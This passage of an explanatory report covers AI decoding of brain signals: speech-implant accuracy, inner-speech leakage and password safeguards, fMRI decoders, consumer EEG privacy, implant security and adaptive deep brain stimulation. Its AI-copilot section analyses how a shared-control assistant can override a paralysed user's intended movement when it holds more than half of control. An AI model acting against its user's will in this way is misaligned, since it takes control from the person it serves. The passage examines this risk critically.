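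Brain signals drift over time, so a decoder that works on Monday may be less accurate by Friday. Card and colleagues' network learns a small correction for each day and keeps training in the background while the participant talks. Before each session, they also retrain it on his earlier recordings, including everyday sentences he has confirmed were right.

### When the language model overrules the brain

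The decoder most often confuses phonemes that people make with similar movements, such as "p" and "b". The language model helps to choose between them. A simplified version of the score for each candidate word is

score = log P_neural + α · log P_language

where P_neural is the probability from the brain signals, P_language is the probability from the language model, and α sets how much the language model counts. With α = 1, this is the same as multiplying the two probabilities. Here are some made-up numbers for the last word of the sentence about soup:

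| Candidate | Neural evidence | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pole | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| bowl | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The brain signals favour "pole", but "bowl" still comes out about 86 times as likely. The same mechanism makes odd sentences harder to say. If the man meant "pole" as a joke, the brain signals would have to favour it by more than 200 to 1 for the word to appear on the screen.

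Language models make a large difference because small phoneme errors add up. *iPhoneme* (2026) describes a decoder for the same man's recordings that used a language model of phoneme sequences. It got 7.9 percent of phonemes wrong but 26.6 percent of words. That is close to the 28 percent expected for four-phoneme words if the errors are independent (1 − 0.921⁴ ≈ 0.28).

### How accurate are speech implants?

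Researchers usually report the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that someone would have to substitute, delete or insert to correct the decoded sentence, and N is the number of words in the intended one. If a person tries to say "do not move the chair" and the screen shows "do move the big chair", fixing it takes one insertion and one deletion, so the rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. Every word counts equally, so losing "not" is no worse than adding "big".

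In 2023 two implants reached useful speeds but still got about a quarter of words wrong. Willett and colleagues (2023) describe one of them, the Stanford implant, in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*. The other, by Metzger and colleagues, used electrodes on the brain's surface. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that the Stanford decoder's phoneme error rate was 19.7 percent before the language model was applied. By the same arithmetic as above, more than half of all words would have been wrong without the language model, so it was already correcting most of the mistakes.

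The UC Davis team then made the biggest advance, reported in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024). After 30 minutes of training data, the system got 0.44 percent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day, with 1.4 more hours of data and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 9.8 percent wrong. The error rate later fell to 2.5 percent. For comparison, the team put the error rate of ordinary smartphone dictation at about 5 percent.

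| Study | User | Training data | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Woman with ALS | 16.8 hours | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Woman paralysed by a stroke | 17.7 hours | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Man with ALS | 1.9 hours at first, then months of use | 125,000 | 32 | 9.8%, later 2.5% |
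| Card and colleagues, 2026, speaking with his voice | The same man | Nearly two years of use | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthing silently | The same man | Nearly two years of use | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The best speed and the best accuracy in the 2026 paper come from different conditions. The man exceeded 99 percent accuracy, at about 31 words a minute, when he used his voice to copy sentences from a screen. In daily life he switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring, and averaged 56 words a minute over the whole period.

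His own ratings better reflect everyday accuracy. Of 183,060 sentences, he marked 53 percent as exactly right straight away and corrected another 13 percent. He called 26 percent "mostly correct", by which he meant that at least two thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8 percent were wrong. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, a 3.5 percent word error rate would leave about 68 percent of them perfect (0.965^10.7 ≈ 0.68). The real figure was lower, probably because conversation is less predictable than prompted text and because he used an older decoder for most of the period.

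This is still a huge improvement on the 6 to 7 words a minute he managed through a trained interpreter or with a head-controlled mouse. But the 2024 and 2026 results come from the same man, so the later paper shows that the implant lasts, not that it would work as well for someone else. The equipment is also cumbersome. A carer has to connect cables to two metal sockets in his skull, setup takes about 20 minutes, and he can only use the system at home because it needs four computers on a cart.

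### Mandarin and typing

*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a 43-year-old woman who had electrodes on the surface of her brain while doctors located the source of her epileptic seizures. She could speak normally and read aloud from a screen.

A language model has more difficulty correcting misread phonemes in Mandarin than in English, because most Mandarin syllables have only a few phonemes and changing one usually produces another real syllable. Qian and colleagues therefore trained one network to recognise 394 whole syllables and another to recognise the four tones. The syllable network was right 71 percent of the time and the tone network 69 percent. A language model then picked the written character, since a syllable with a given tone can correspond to more than 20 characters.

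After about nine hours of recordings, the system decoded sentences in real time at 50 characters a minute. It got 61.5 percent of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1 percent with the language model. The test was easier than real use. The woman paused between words, and because time was short, the software used sound to detect when she started speaking, which wouldn't work for someone who has lost their speech.

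Researchers at Meta tried to decode text without surgery in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025). Thirty-five healthy volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them while MEG or EEG sensors recorded their brain activity. A neural network predicted the characters, and a language model corrected them. In the final text, 32 percent of characters were wrong with MEG and 67 percent with EEG. Even the MEG result, which requires a MEG scanner, is far worse than an error rate of 2.5 percent per word. The errors also suggest that the decoder relied on signals for finger movements. The experiment didn't test whether the method would work for paralysed people, who could only attempt those movements.

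### What people see, remember and think

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, distinguish between language that people articulate, language they imagine without trying to speak, and language they hear or read. They also warn that "decoded text" can refer to different kinds of output. A system may pick the best match from a list of candidates, transcribe exact words, or produce a sentence with roughly the right meaning. Scores on these three tasks aren't comparable.

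*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) generated written descriptions of videos from fMRI recordings, aiming to capture the videos' meaning. A language model first turned captions of the videos into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and a simple linear model learned to predict those numbers from brain activity. To describe a new video, the software repeatedly changed the words of a draft to bring its numbers closer to those predicted from brain activity. A draft might begin as "a person" and end as "a person jumps into the water".

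The method also worked on videos people recalled from memory, and it didn't need signals from the brain's main language areas, so it could help patients who have lost language itself. However, the software's language model supplies the grammar and wording, so a wrong description can be as fluent as a right one. The participants were also cooperating, inside a scanner, and thinking about something the researcher had chosen.

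Free thought is harder to decode because researchers have no record of what the person was thinking. Without one, they can't easily train a decoder or check its answers. With attempted speech, they know the sentence the person was prompted to say, and with a video, they know the caption. Some researchers have decoded words that people deliberately imagined saying, which raises its own privacy problems, but none of these systems transcribes whatever is on a person's mind.

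### Decoders trained on many people

Most of these experiments trained their decoders on data from a single person. A decoder trained on many people could need less data from a new user, just as the digital twin trained on several mice needed less data from a new mouse. Researchers call such decoders neural foundation models.

The difficulty is that electrodes in two brains never record corresponding neurons. A common solution gives each person a small input layer and shares the rest of the network:

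prediction = f(Aᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the recording from person i, Aᵢ translates it into a common format, and f is the part that everyone shares. Learning Aᵢ takes far less data than learning f.

This has worked well for images. In *MindEye2* (2024), Paul Scotti and colleagues trained a model on fMRI recordings of seven people looking at photographs, then adapted it to an eighth. One hour of scanning the eighth person was enough to produce recognisable reconstructions of the photographs, compared with up to 40 hours per person in the full dataset. As with mind captioning, a generative model fills in plausible details that may not have come from the brain.

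Results for movement and language are more mixed. Joel Ye and colleagues, in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), trained a transformer on 2,000 hours of implant recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people. It improved decoding on eight tasks, but they doubted that larger models would overcome the differences between sensors or the repetitiveness of the recorded movements. Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words. Decoding kept improving with more data, but recording a lot from each person worked better than repeating the same material with many people. Shared models can therefore shorten calibration, but a new user still has to provide some recordings.

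### Implants in late 2026

Estimates of how many people have brain implants depend on whether they include short-term implants. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* puts the number of volunteers with long-lasting implants at fewer than 100 worldwide. Precision Neuroscience (2026) reports that almost 100 patients have received its surface array, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the array for up to 30 days of use, and the company has not yet done its long-term study.

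This table separates what companies have done in people from what they have yet to show.

| Company | Done in people | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Cursor control through threads in the cortex | Results of its ALS trial |
| Neuracle | Implant approved in China in March 2026 | A record of safety in routine use |
| Synchron | Computer control by ten people with a first-generation implant in a vein | A second-generation implant that performs as planned |
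| Precision Neuroscience | Temporary recordings from the brain's surface | A long-term implant study |
| Paradromics | Temporary implant in June 2025, then a first trial participant | Evidence that it restores speech |

Neuralink's trial was open for enrolment in December 2026 (John-Anyaehie, 2026, *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control*). It will test whether the implant helps people with severe paralysis use computers. Paradromics is aiming directly at speech. The FDA allowed its study in November 2025, according to University of Michigan Health, which implanted the company's first trial participant.

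Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, identifies the device that China approved as Neuracle's NEO. NEO is simpler than the speech implants. Its eight electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, and people paralysed by spinal injuries use it to open and close a robotic glove. The approval is an important step for the industry, but it shows little about how much a decoder can read.

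Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube that doctors thread through the jugular vein until it lies next to the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. In the American trial of the first version, all six participants went a year without a serious device-related problem in the brain or blood vessels, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. The company began testing a wireless second version in spring 2026. Wired then reported that the trial had stopped taking new volunteers because the device wasn't working properly, and two of the five US centres it contacted confirmed the pause, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron blamed the cable that carries signals from the implant to its electronics, but called the pause voluntary and said it had found no safety problem.

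Neuralink had a hardware failure too. The company acknowledged that some of the implant's threads pulled out of the brain of its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, weeks after his surgery in 2024 (Popular Science, *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'*). Arbaugh later said that about 85 percent of the threads had pulled out (Popular Science, *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*). Neuralink rewrote its signal-decoding software, and his cursor control became better than before. A good decoder can evidently make up for a lot of lost hardware, so good performance is weak evidence that an implant is intact.

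Ultrasound companies are at an earlier stage. Merge Labs, which OpenAI helped fund, announced in January 2026 that it would develop interfaces using ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes. Yang and colleagues found that functional ultrasound studies of language had mapped the brain areas involved and tested feasibility, but had not yet shown that the method can decode what a person is saying.

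### Surgical and long-term risks

Putting electrodes into the brain can cause bleeding, stroke, swelling, infection or seizures. The best figures on these risks come from BrainGate, the US research programme that includes the UC Davis implant. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews the programme's record from 2004 to 2021, when 14 people had implants for an average of 872 days.

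The researchers recorded 68 device-related problems over 12,203 days, or about two per person per year. Six were serious, or one for every five and a half years of use. About half of the 68 involved irritated skin around the metal socket, and nobody had a brain infection that needed hospital treatment or removal of the device. Some other complications were related more to patients' medication than to the device. Two people with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when they were either not taking preventive drugs as planned or not taking them at all. Another developed a blood clot in the lung while doctors were withholding a blood thinner.

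Surface electrodes also have risks. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts the risk of infection at 1 to 3 percent and the risk of symptomatic bleeding at up to 4 percent for electrodes under the brain's outer membrane. Xing and colleagues caution that most such figures come from epilepsy patients, who have the electrodes for days or weeks rather than years. An implant in a vein could cause a clot, so the four people in Synchron's Australian trial took two blood-thinning drugs for three months and aspirin for the rest of the year. Scans found no blockages. In sheep, however, tissue grew over the device and the vein wall changed shape, though the electrical readings stayed stable.

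Slow damage is hard to detect in a living person. Researchers examined 980 electrodes removed from three people after roughly three to six years and found damaged coatings, insulation and tips. Electrical tests reflected the damage better for some materials than for others. A normal scan can't rule out microscopic injury, and a change in the signal may be unrelated to the tissue.

Losing a working device can be harmful in itself. A woman in Utrecht with ALS used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Control became unreliable over time, though nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation.

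The small number of patients leaves most long-term risks unknown. If a complication affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest risk that a clean record can't exclude with 95 percent confidence:

- 6 people, as in Synchron's US trial: 39 percent
- 14 people, as in BrainGate: 19 percent
- 300 people: 1 percent

A complication that affects one patient in ten could therefore easily have gone unseen in either trial. Combining trials would help less than it seems, because researchers can learn little about electrodes in the cortex from a problem with a vein implant, and several papers may describe the same patient. Researchers also count differently, some by patient and others by days with the implant or hours of use. Xing and colleagues decline to rank the designs by safety. They want all trials to record the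 same basic information, including software versions and the final outcome for every implant, so that doctors can compare results as more people receive implants.

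## What can go wrong when AI reads neural signals?

A brain implant can be medically safe and still harm its user through its software. The decoder might display private words or words the user never chose. An AI assistant might guess wrongly what the user wants and act on that guess. Someone else might copy the recordings or tamper with the device. Researchers have demonstrated versions of most of these failures in laboratories, but they have much less evidence about how often the failures affect people in daily life.

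### Inner speech

Speech implants decode attempts to speak, but the same electrodes might also pick up the silent self-talk that many people have. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including the man with the UC Davis implant and another man who could move only his eyes.

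The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, listened to them and read them silently. In one woman with ALS, a simple classifier identified 98 percent of the attempted words and 73 percent of the imagined ones, while guessing would get 14 percent right. In another woman, it was more accurate on words she heard than on words she tried to say. Each word produced a similar pattern of brain activity in all four tasks, but the pattern was weaker when the participants weren't trying to speak.

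Three participants then imagined sentences that the researchers had given them. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14 to 33 percent of words wrong in real time. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried, it got 26 to 54 percent wrong. All three preferred imagining speech to attempting it because imagining took less effort. Developers therefore have a good reason to build inner-speech decoders despite the risk to privacy.

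These were sentences the participants meant to share. To find out whether private speech would leak too, Kunz and colleagues gave them tasks that people often do by talking to themselves:

- **Remembering arrows.** A woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Activity in a speech area revealed each direction better than chance before she moved. It revealed nothing when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised a drawing that required similar movements. Telling her to remember the arrows in words made the signal stronger. A second participant showed a weaker effect.
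- **Counting shapes.** Two participants counted between 10 and 20 coloured shapes on a crowded grid. A decoder that could output only numbers produced larger numbers as the count went on.
- **Free thought.** The same two participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced an average of 22 words for one and 9 for the other, compared with 6 and 5 when they tried to clear their minds.

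The leaks were small. In the counting task, the ordinary decoder with its full vocabulary found an average of 0.45 numbers per trial for one participant and 2 for the other. The text decoded from free thought was mostly gibberish, with no complete, intelligible sentences. The researchers warn that many people's inner monologue may never be clear enough to decode. But they found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance, so a developer could unintentionally build a device that leaks imagined speech.

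### Two safeguards

Attempted and inner speech differ in one useful way. Apart from the pattern for each word, average activity shifts when a person is really trying to speak. Kunz and colleagues call the direction of this shift the motor-intent dimension. If c_a is the average activity during attempted speech and c_i is the average during inner speech, the direction is

v = (c_a − c_i) / ‖c_a − c_i‖

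In a made-up example with two measurements, c_a is (6, 4) and c_i is (2, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying each number in an average by the matching number in v and adding the products gives a score of 7.2 for attempted speech and 2.2 for inner speech. A new recording of (5, 3) scores 5.8, so it looks more like attempted speech. After this dimension was removed from real recordings, a classifier still recognised the words but confused attempted and inner speech more often.

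Their safeguard for ordinary speech implants was to train the decoder on both attempted and inner speech, labeling all the inner speech as silence. This prevented most unwanted output without making the decoding of attempted speech less accurate, but they tested it only on stored recordings. They also note that the UC Davis implant had already shown few false activations without this training.

An implant designed to decode inner speech can't ignore it, so it needs a different safeguard. The researchers used a password. The decoder produced nothing until the user imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang", a phrase unlikely to come up by accident. In real-time tests with one woman, the system behaved correctly in 79 of 80 trials.

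At that rate, a person who silently said 1,000 sentences would see about 12 mistakes, in which the system either showed a private sentence or missed an intended one. With so few trials, the true error rate could be as high as 7 percent. The researchers also supplied the test sentences, and a person's own wandering thoughts might be harder to keep out. A user could unlock the system once per conversation to save effort, but then everything they said to themselves during it might appear.

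Both safeguards control only what the software displays, so the recording still contains inner speech. Anyone with the raw data and enough labelled examples could train a decoder that doesn't require the password. The examples of inner speech used to train one decoder to output nothing could even help train another to transcribe it. The safeguards therefore protect well against accidental decoding, but not against a company, hospital or thief that wants to decode inner speech.

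### How much cooperation does a decoder need?

Decoders that work from outside the skull could affect many more people. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to produce continuous text from the brain activity of people listening to stories or imagining telling them. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time.

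The researchers also tested whether the decoder could work on an unwilling person. It produced nothing intelligible for people it hadn't been trained on, and a trained participant could defeat it by thinking about something else. Training took about 16 hours in a scanner. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) said there was probably a very long way to go before anyone needed to worry about scanners detecting their thoughts.

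The training requirement has since become much weaker. *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) describes a version that adapts to a new person after they watch short silent films for about an hour. Aphasia is a disorder that makes it hard to produce or understand language, so many patients couldn't follow the hours of stories that the old method required. The new method compares the new person's brain responses to the films with those of someone who already has a fully trained decoder. From these responses, a converter learns to translate the new person's brain activity into the other person's.

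In an earlier test on three people, Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, compared the results. They measured how far the decoded text exceeded chance, in standard deviations:

| Data from the new person | Score above chance |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes of silent films, with a converter | 8.3 |
| 70 minutes of stories, with a converter | 9.2 |
| 10 hours of stories, with the person's own decoder | 15.3 |

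Silent films therefore gave a little over half of the performance in about an eighth of the time. A large amount of data from one person still works best. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) likewise found that recording more from each person worked better than adding people, though it had only eight participants.

The new decoder still needs a willing participant, who can defeat it by thinking about other things. But someone who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner may not realise that the recordings could help to decode language. Tang and Huth raise this problem themselves and call for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy. The problem is more serious for people who can't easily give informed consent. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* suggests using silent films to map how meaning is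 represented in the brains of children and people with language disorders. This could be medically valuable, but a parent or carer would often have to decide what else researchers may do with the data.

None of this amounts to secret mind-reading, because fMRI still requires a person to lie motionless inside a large machine, and the published experiments used volunteers. A person can resist decoding by thinking about something else during a scan, but resistance may work less well on stored data, because they can't change a recording they have already made.

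### Words the user did not choose

A decoder can also add false details. When a participant in the 2023 experiment heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. UT Austin gives this as an example of capturing the gist, which is impressive for a brain scan. But it would be badly wrong as a record of what somebody said, because it changes both the person and the facts.

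The risk of error grows as the brain signal gets weaker and the language model fills in more of the text. *Brain-CLIPLM* describes a system that extracts keywords from EEG and has a large language model write a sentence around them. If the keywords are "doctor", "daughter" and "hospital", the model might write "My daughter is a doctor at the hospital" or "The doctor sent my daughter to hospital". Both are fluent, and a reader can't tell from the text which parts came from the brain. Researchers can measure the problem by giving the language model random keywords and checking how much lower its sentences score. If the scores barely change, the sentences depend mostly on the language model rather than the brain signal.

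In the free-thought experiment by Kunz and colleagues, the decoder still produced about five words per trial when participants tried to clear their minds. Nobody could tell whether those words were stray thoughts or decoder errors. The researchers decided not to publish the text from this experiment, partly because they weren't sure it represented what the participants had been thinking.

Speech implants already produce wrong output in everyday use. The man with the UC Davis implant told Card and colleagues that he rated a sentence "mostly correct" based on the percentage of words that were right. That rule is sensible for conversation, but "do not give me the injection" would still count as mostly correct if the implant left out "not", which reverses the meaning.

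### Responsibility and the cost of checking

If the AI decodes a sentence wrongly and this leads to an unwanted treatment or a broken contract, it isn't obvious who is responsible. *AI and Neurotechnology* points out that a machine-learning system always has some error rate, even when no programmer has made a mistake. The patient never intended the words, the surgeon may have done everything properly, and the language model may come from a company that doesn't know about the patient.

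Holding users responsible for whatever they confirm would be unfair if correcting a sentence takes so much effort that they regularly let mistakes stand. It makes more sense for the amount of checking to depend on what is at stake. A joke needs no checking, but for consent to surgery, a doctor could ask the question in two different ways and have the patient answer by some means that doesn't rely on the decoder, such as eye movements.

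The cost in speed is easy to estimate. If a sentence has n words, takes t seconds to produce and takes c seconds to confirm, the speed in words per minute is

60n / (t + c)

The UC Davis man's sentences averaged 10.7 words, so each would take about 11.5 seconds at his everyday speed of 56 words a minute. If he took 3 seconds to confirm each sentence, he would slow down to about 44 words a minute, a loss of roughly a fifth. Confirming only one sentence in ten would reduce his speed to about 55. The 3 seconds is a guess, and the true figure would depend on how he confirmed, but the calculation suggests that he could check important sentences with little loss of speed, but not every sentence.

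Developers could also be responsible for keeping evidence of how the software chose each word. The software already calculates how strongly the brain signals and the language model each support a word. If it stored both scores, an investigator could later check whether the language model had outweighed the brain signals. The log would also record everything the person had said, which would create a privacy risk.

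When AI helps write messages as well as decode neural signals, it becomes less clear whose words they are. Singularity Hub's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025) mentions a Neuralink trial participant who used the chatbot Grok to help draft messages so that he could communicate faster. People without implants also use chatbots this way, but someone who communicates slowly has a stronger incentive to accept a draft that is nearly right. Friends may also have no other way to learn how that person would have put it.

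### AI copilots

An AI copilot guesses what a user is trying to do and helps them do it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an experiment by Jonathan Kao's laboratory with three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned their brain signals into movement while a second AI system used a camera to infer their goal.

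In one task, the participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man's cursor control improved almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. He moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it.

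To see how the user could lose control, consider a simple way of sharing it:

movement = (1 − α) · u_brain + α · u_AI

Here u_brain is the movement decoded from the brain, u_AI is the movement the copilot recommends, and α is the copilot's share of control. Suppose the user pushes left at full strength (−1), the copilot pushes right at full strength (+1), and α is 0.7. The arm moves right at 0.4 of full strength. At any α above 0.5, the user can't override a full-strength command from the copilot. At a low α, the user keeps control but gets less help with a noisy signal. A better system would reduce α when the user keeps pushing the other way, but with EEG it is hard to tell real resistance from noise.

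The experiment didn't test this kind of conflict. The participants were following instructions, and the cursor and blocks had a small set of obvious destinations, so a copilot could do well without understanding what the participants wanted beyond the task. Goals are less obvious at a dinner table, where someone might reach towards a glass to push it away. Researchers could test agency more fairly by having participants change their minds halfway through or choose an unlikely goal, then counting how often the copilot hindered them.

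In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer not involved in the work, said the approach helps users without taking control away from them. He cautioned that it had been tried on only one patient, with tasks that weren't designed to resemble daily life. The patient was paralyzed from the waist down, which generally leaves the arms working, and so was not typical of the people who most need such a device. Mark Cook of the University of Melbourne was more worried. "Shared autonomy must not come at the cost of user autonomy," he said, according to Singularity Hub.

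Users want control as well as speed. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control themselves, even though highly autonomous systems could outperform direct brain control. But without such systems, many paralysed people have to ask a carer, who may also misunderstand them or be busy. In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the copilot study's researchers argues that a copilot could let people do daily tasks that now require constant help.

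This argument is strong for tasks like picking up a cup, but weaker for choices that express a person's opinions or affect someone else, where a quick wrong guess could be worse than no help. Users should be able to set the copilot's share of control for each kind of task, and to stop it with a signal it can't reinterpret.

### Consumer headsets and reused recordings

A company can learn something about a person from EEG without decoding a sentence. EEG contains signs of drowsiness, for example, and something a person recognises can produce a distinctive change in voltage about 300 milliseconds after it appears. Consumer EEG headsets can't transcribe thoughts, though. Even Meta's laboratory system, which decoded typing rather than thought, got 67 percent of characters wrong with EEG.

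In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2012), Ivan Martinovic and colleagues used this response to try to infer private facts about volunteers, such as their bank or the area where they lived. The volunteers wore a consumer headset while viewing a series of images. The recordings reduced the uncertainty by about 15 to 40 percent compared with random guessing. For ten equally likely answers, that would cut the uncertainty from 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) to between 2.8 and 2.0 bits, which is like choosing among seven or four answers instead of ten. The recordings therefore leaked some private information, but not enough to identify the answers reliably, and the researchers controlled what the volunteers saw.

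For now, the companies' own access to the data may matter more than hidden attacks. Jared Genser, Stephen Damianos and Rafael Yuste reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024) and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. These policies don't prove that any company has misused the data, but customers have little protection if a company changes its plans or owner.

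Companies also have a reason to keep recordings, because more data make better decoders. d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, combined seven public datasets with two of their own to train Meta's word decoder. Reusing public data is normal in science and spares volunteers from repeating experiments. But people who gave recordings to a university years ago may not have expected a social media company to train a decoder on them.

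Deleting names from neural recordings doesn't fully protect privacy, because a future decoder might extract information that nobody could find when the volunteer signed the consent form. Researchers could ask for separate permission to train models, limit how long they keep raw recordings, and share only the measurements that a project needs. Processing signals on the device itself, if it is in daily use, would avoid creating a large central collection but give developers less data for improving accuracy.

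### Security of recording and stimulating devices

*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) is the main published security analysis of newer implants. It considers attackers who have physical access, a direct connection to the device, access to the same local network, or access from anywhere on the internet. It concentrates on the connections that newer devices use for software updates and data transfer, because an implant is hard to reach physically.

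What an attacker could do depends on whether the device only records or also stimulates. This table adapts their list of harms.

| Possible harm | Recording device | Stimulating device | Specific to BCIs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or corrupted data | Yes | Yes, if it stores data | No |
| Disabled device | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a reset may require surgery |
| Wrong words from a speech device | Yes | No | Yes |
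| Unwanted movement | Of a cursor or robotic arm | Possibly of the user's body | Yes |
| Unwanted brain stimulation | No | Yes | Yes |

Closed-loop devices combine both kinds of risk. If somebody altered the recorded signal, the device might respond to a seizure that wasn't happening, even though its stimulation software was working correctly. AI adds another weakness, because altered inputs can cause a decoder to make errors, just as they can with an image classifier. Schroder and colleagues cite research in which changes to a user's surroundings produced unwanted output from a BCI without access to the device.

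Their evidence about attacks on BCIs comes from researchers' demonstrations. For other medical devices, they cite a researcher who remotely attacked an insulin pump in 2011. This is good evidence that manufacturers can overlook basic security, but it doesn't show how likely an attack on a brain implant is.

They also cite a 2020 comparison in which none of seven earlier devices supported encryption. They call these leading products on the market, but the list includes laboratory designs and a Neuralink system from before the company had implanted one in a person, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's implants. It does help to explain why security is difficult. An implant has to use very little power, and encryption leaves less of it for decoding. The researchers who made the comparison set a safety limit of 15 milliwatts. Their own design, HALO, supported encryption within that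 limit, which suggests that the problem can be solved.

Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require encryption, strong checks on who may change the software, and a way to update it without surgery. They also recommend as few network connections as possible. These aims partly conflict, because a device that can receive a security update also has a connection that an attacker might use. But an implant may stay in the body for 10 to 30 years, and never updating it would be worse. Access controls could also delay a doctor at a hospital new to the patient who needs to switch off a malfunctioning stimulator quickly.

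They also imagine an attack on millions of users that disrupts a whole society. That isn't a present danger, because fewer than 100 people worldwide use long-lasting BCIs, and their devices have several different designs. But now is a good time to fix the problem, because a manufacturer can change a design much more easily before it is implanted in thousands of people.

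## What can go wrong when AI changes brain activity?

When a decoder misreads a paralysed person's brain activity, the person can see the wrong words on a screen. But a stimulator's mistake changes how the person moves or feels, and may also impair the judgement they need to notice the mistake. Most of the evidence comes from a form of closed-loop stimulation called adaptive deep brain stimulation, used for Parkinson's disease. The commercial version follows simple rules that a doctor sets. Researchers have begun to replace those rules with algorithms that learn, though mostly in simulations so far.

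### The control loop

Conventional deep brain stimulation delivers the same pulses all day, although a patient's symptoms vary with sleep, movement and the last dose of medication. Adaptive stimulation also records brain activity through the implanted electrodes. It relies on a biomarker, a measurement used as a proxy for the state of the disease, which is usually the strength of the beta rhythm (13 to 30 cycles a second). Strong beta activity tends to accompany slow, stiff movement, and both medication and effective stimulation weaken it.

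The device repeats four steps:

1. Record the voltage near the electrode.
2. Estimate the patient's state, here as the beta power b_t.
3. Choose the next current, A_(t+1).
4. Deliver that current, record the result and adjust again.

With two thresholds, the rule for choosing the current is

- if b_t is above the upper threshold: A_(t+1) = A_t + s
- if b_t is below the lower threshold: A_(t+1) = A_t − s
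- otherwise: A_(t+1) = A_t

where s is the size of each adjustment. The current always stays between a minimum and a maximum that the doctor has chosen.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) explains how doctors typically set the two thresholds. They put the upper one below the patient's peak beta power by 20 percent of its range, and the lower one above the baseline by the same amount. If a patient's beta power varies between 10 and 60 units, the thresholds are 50 and 20. The device raises the current at a reading of 55, lowers it at 15, and leaves it unchanged at 30. In the largest trial, the two-threshold version updated every few minutes, which is fast enough to follow a dose of medication wearing off. A version with a single threshold, which would be 35 for this patient, responded to bursts of beta activity lasting more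 than half a second.

### Results in Parkinson's disease

The FDA approved adaptive stimulation on Medtronic's implants in February 2025, according to *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026). The main evidence is the ADAPT-PD trial, reported in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025). The trial enrolled 68 people already stable on continuous stimulation. Those who tolerated both adaptive versions spent 30 days on each without knowing which was which. Participants used a diary to record their "on-time", the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements.

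With two thresholds, 91 percent of participants met the trial's goal, which was to lose less than two hours of on-time a day compared with continuous stimulation. The researchers set that limit after the fact, and someone who lost an hour and a half every day would count as a success. The individual results, which Koeglsperger and colleagues summarise, are more informative.

| | One threshold | Two thresholds |
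|---|---|---|
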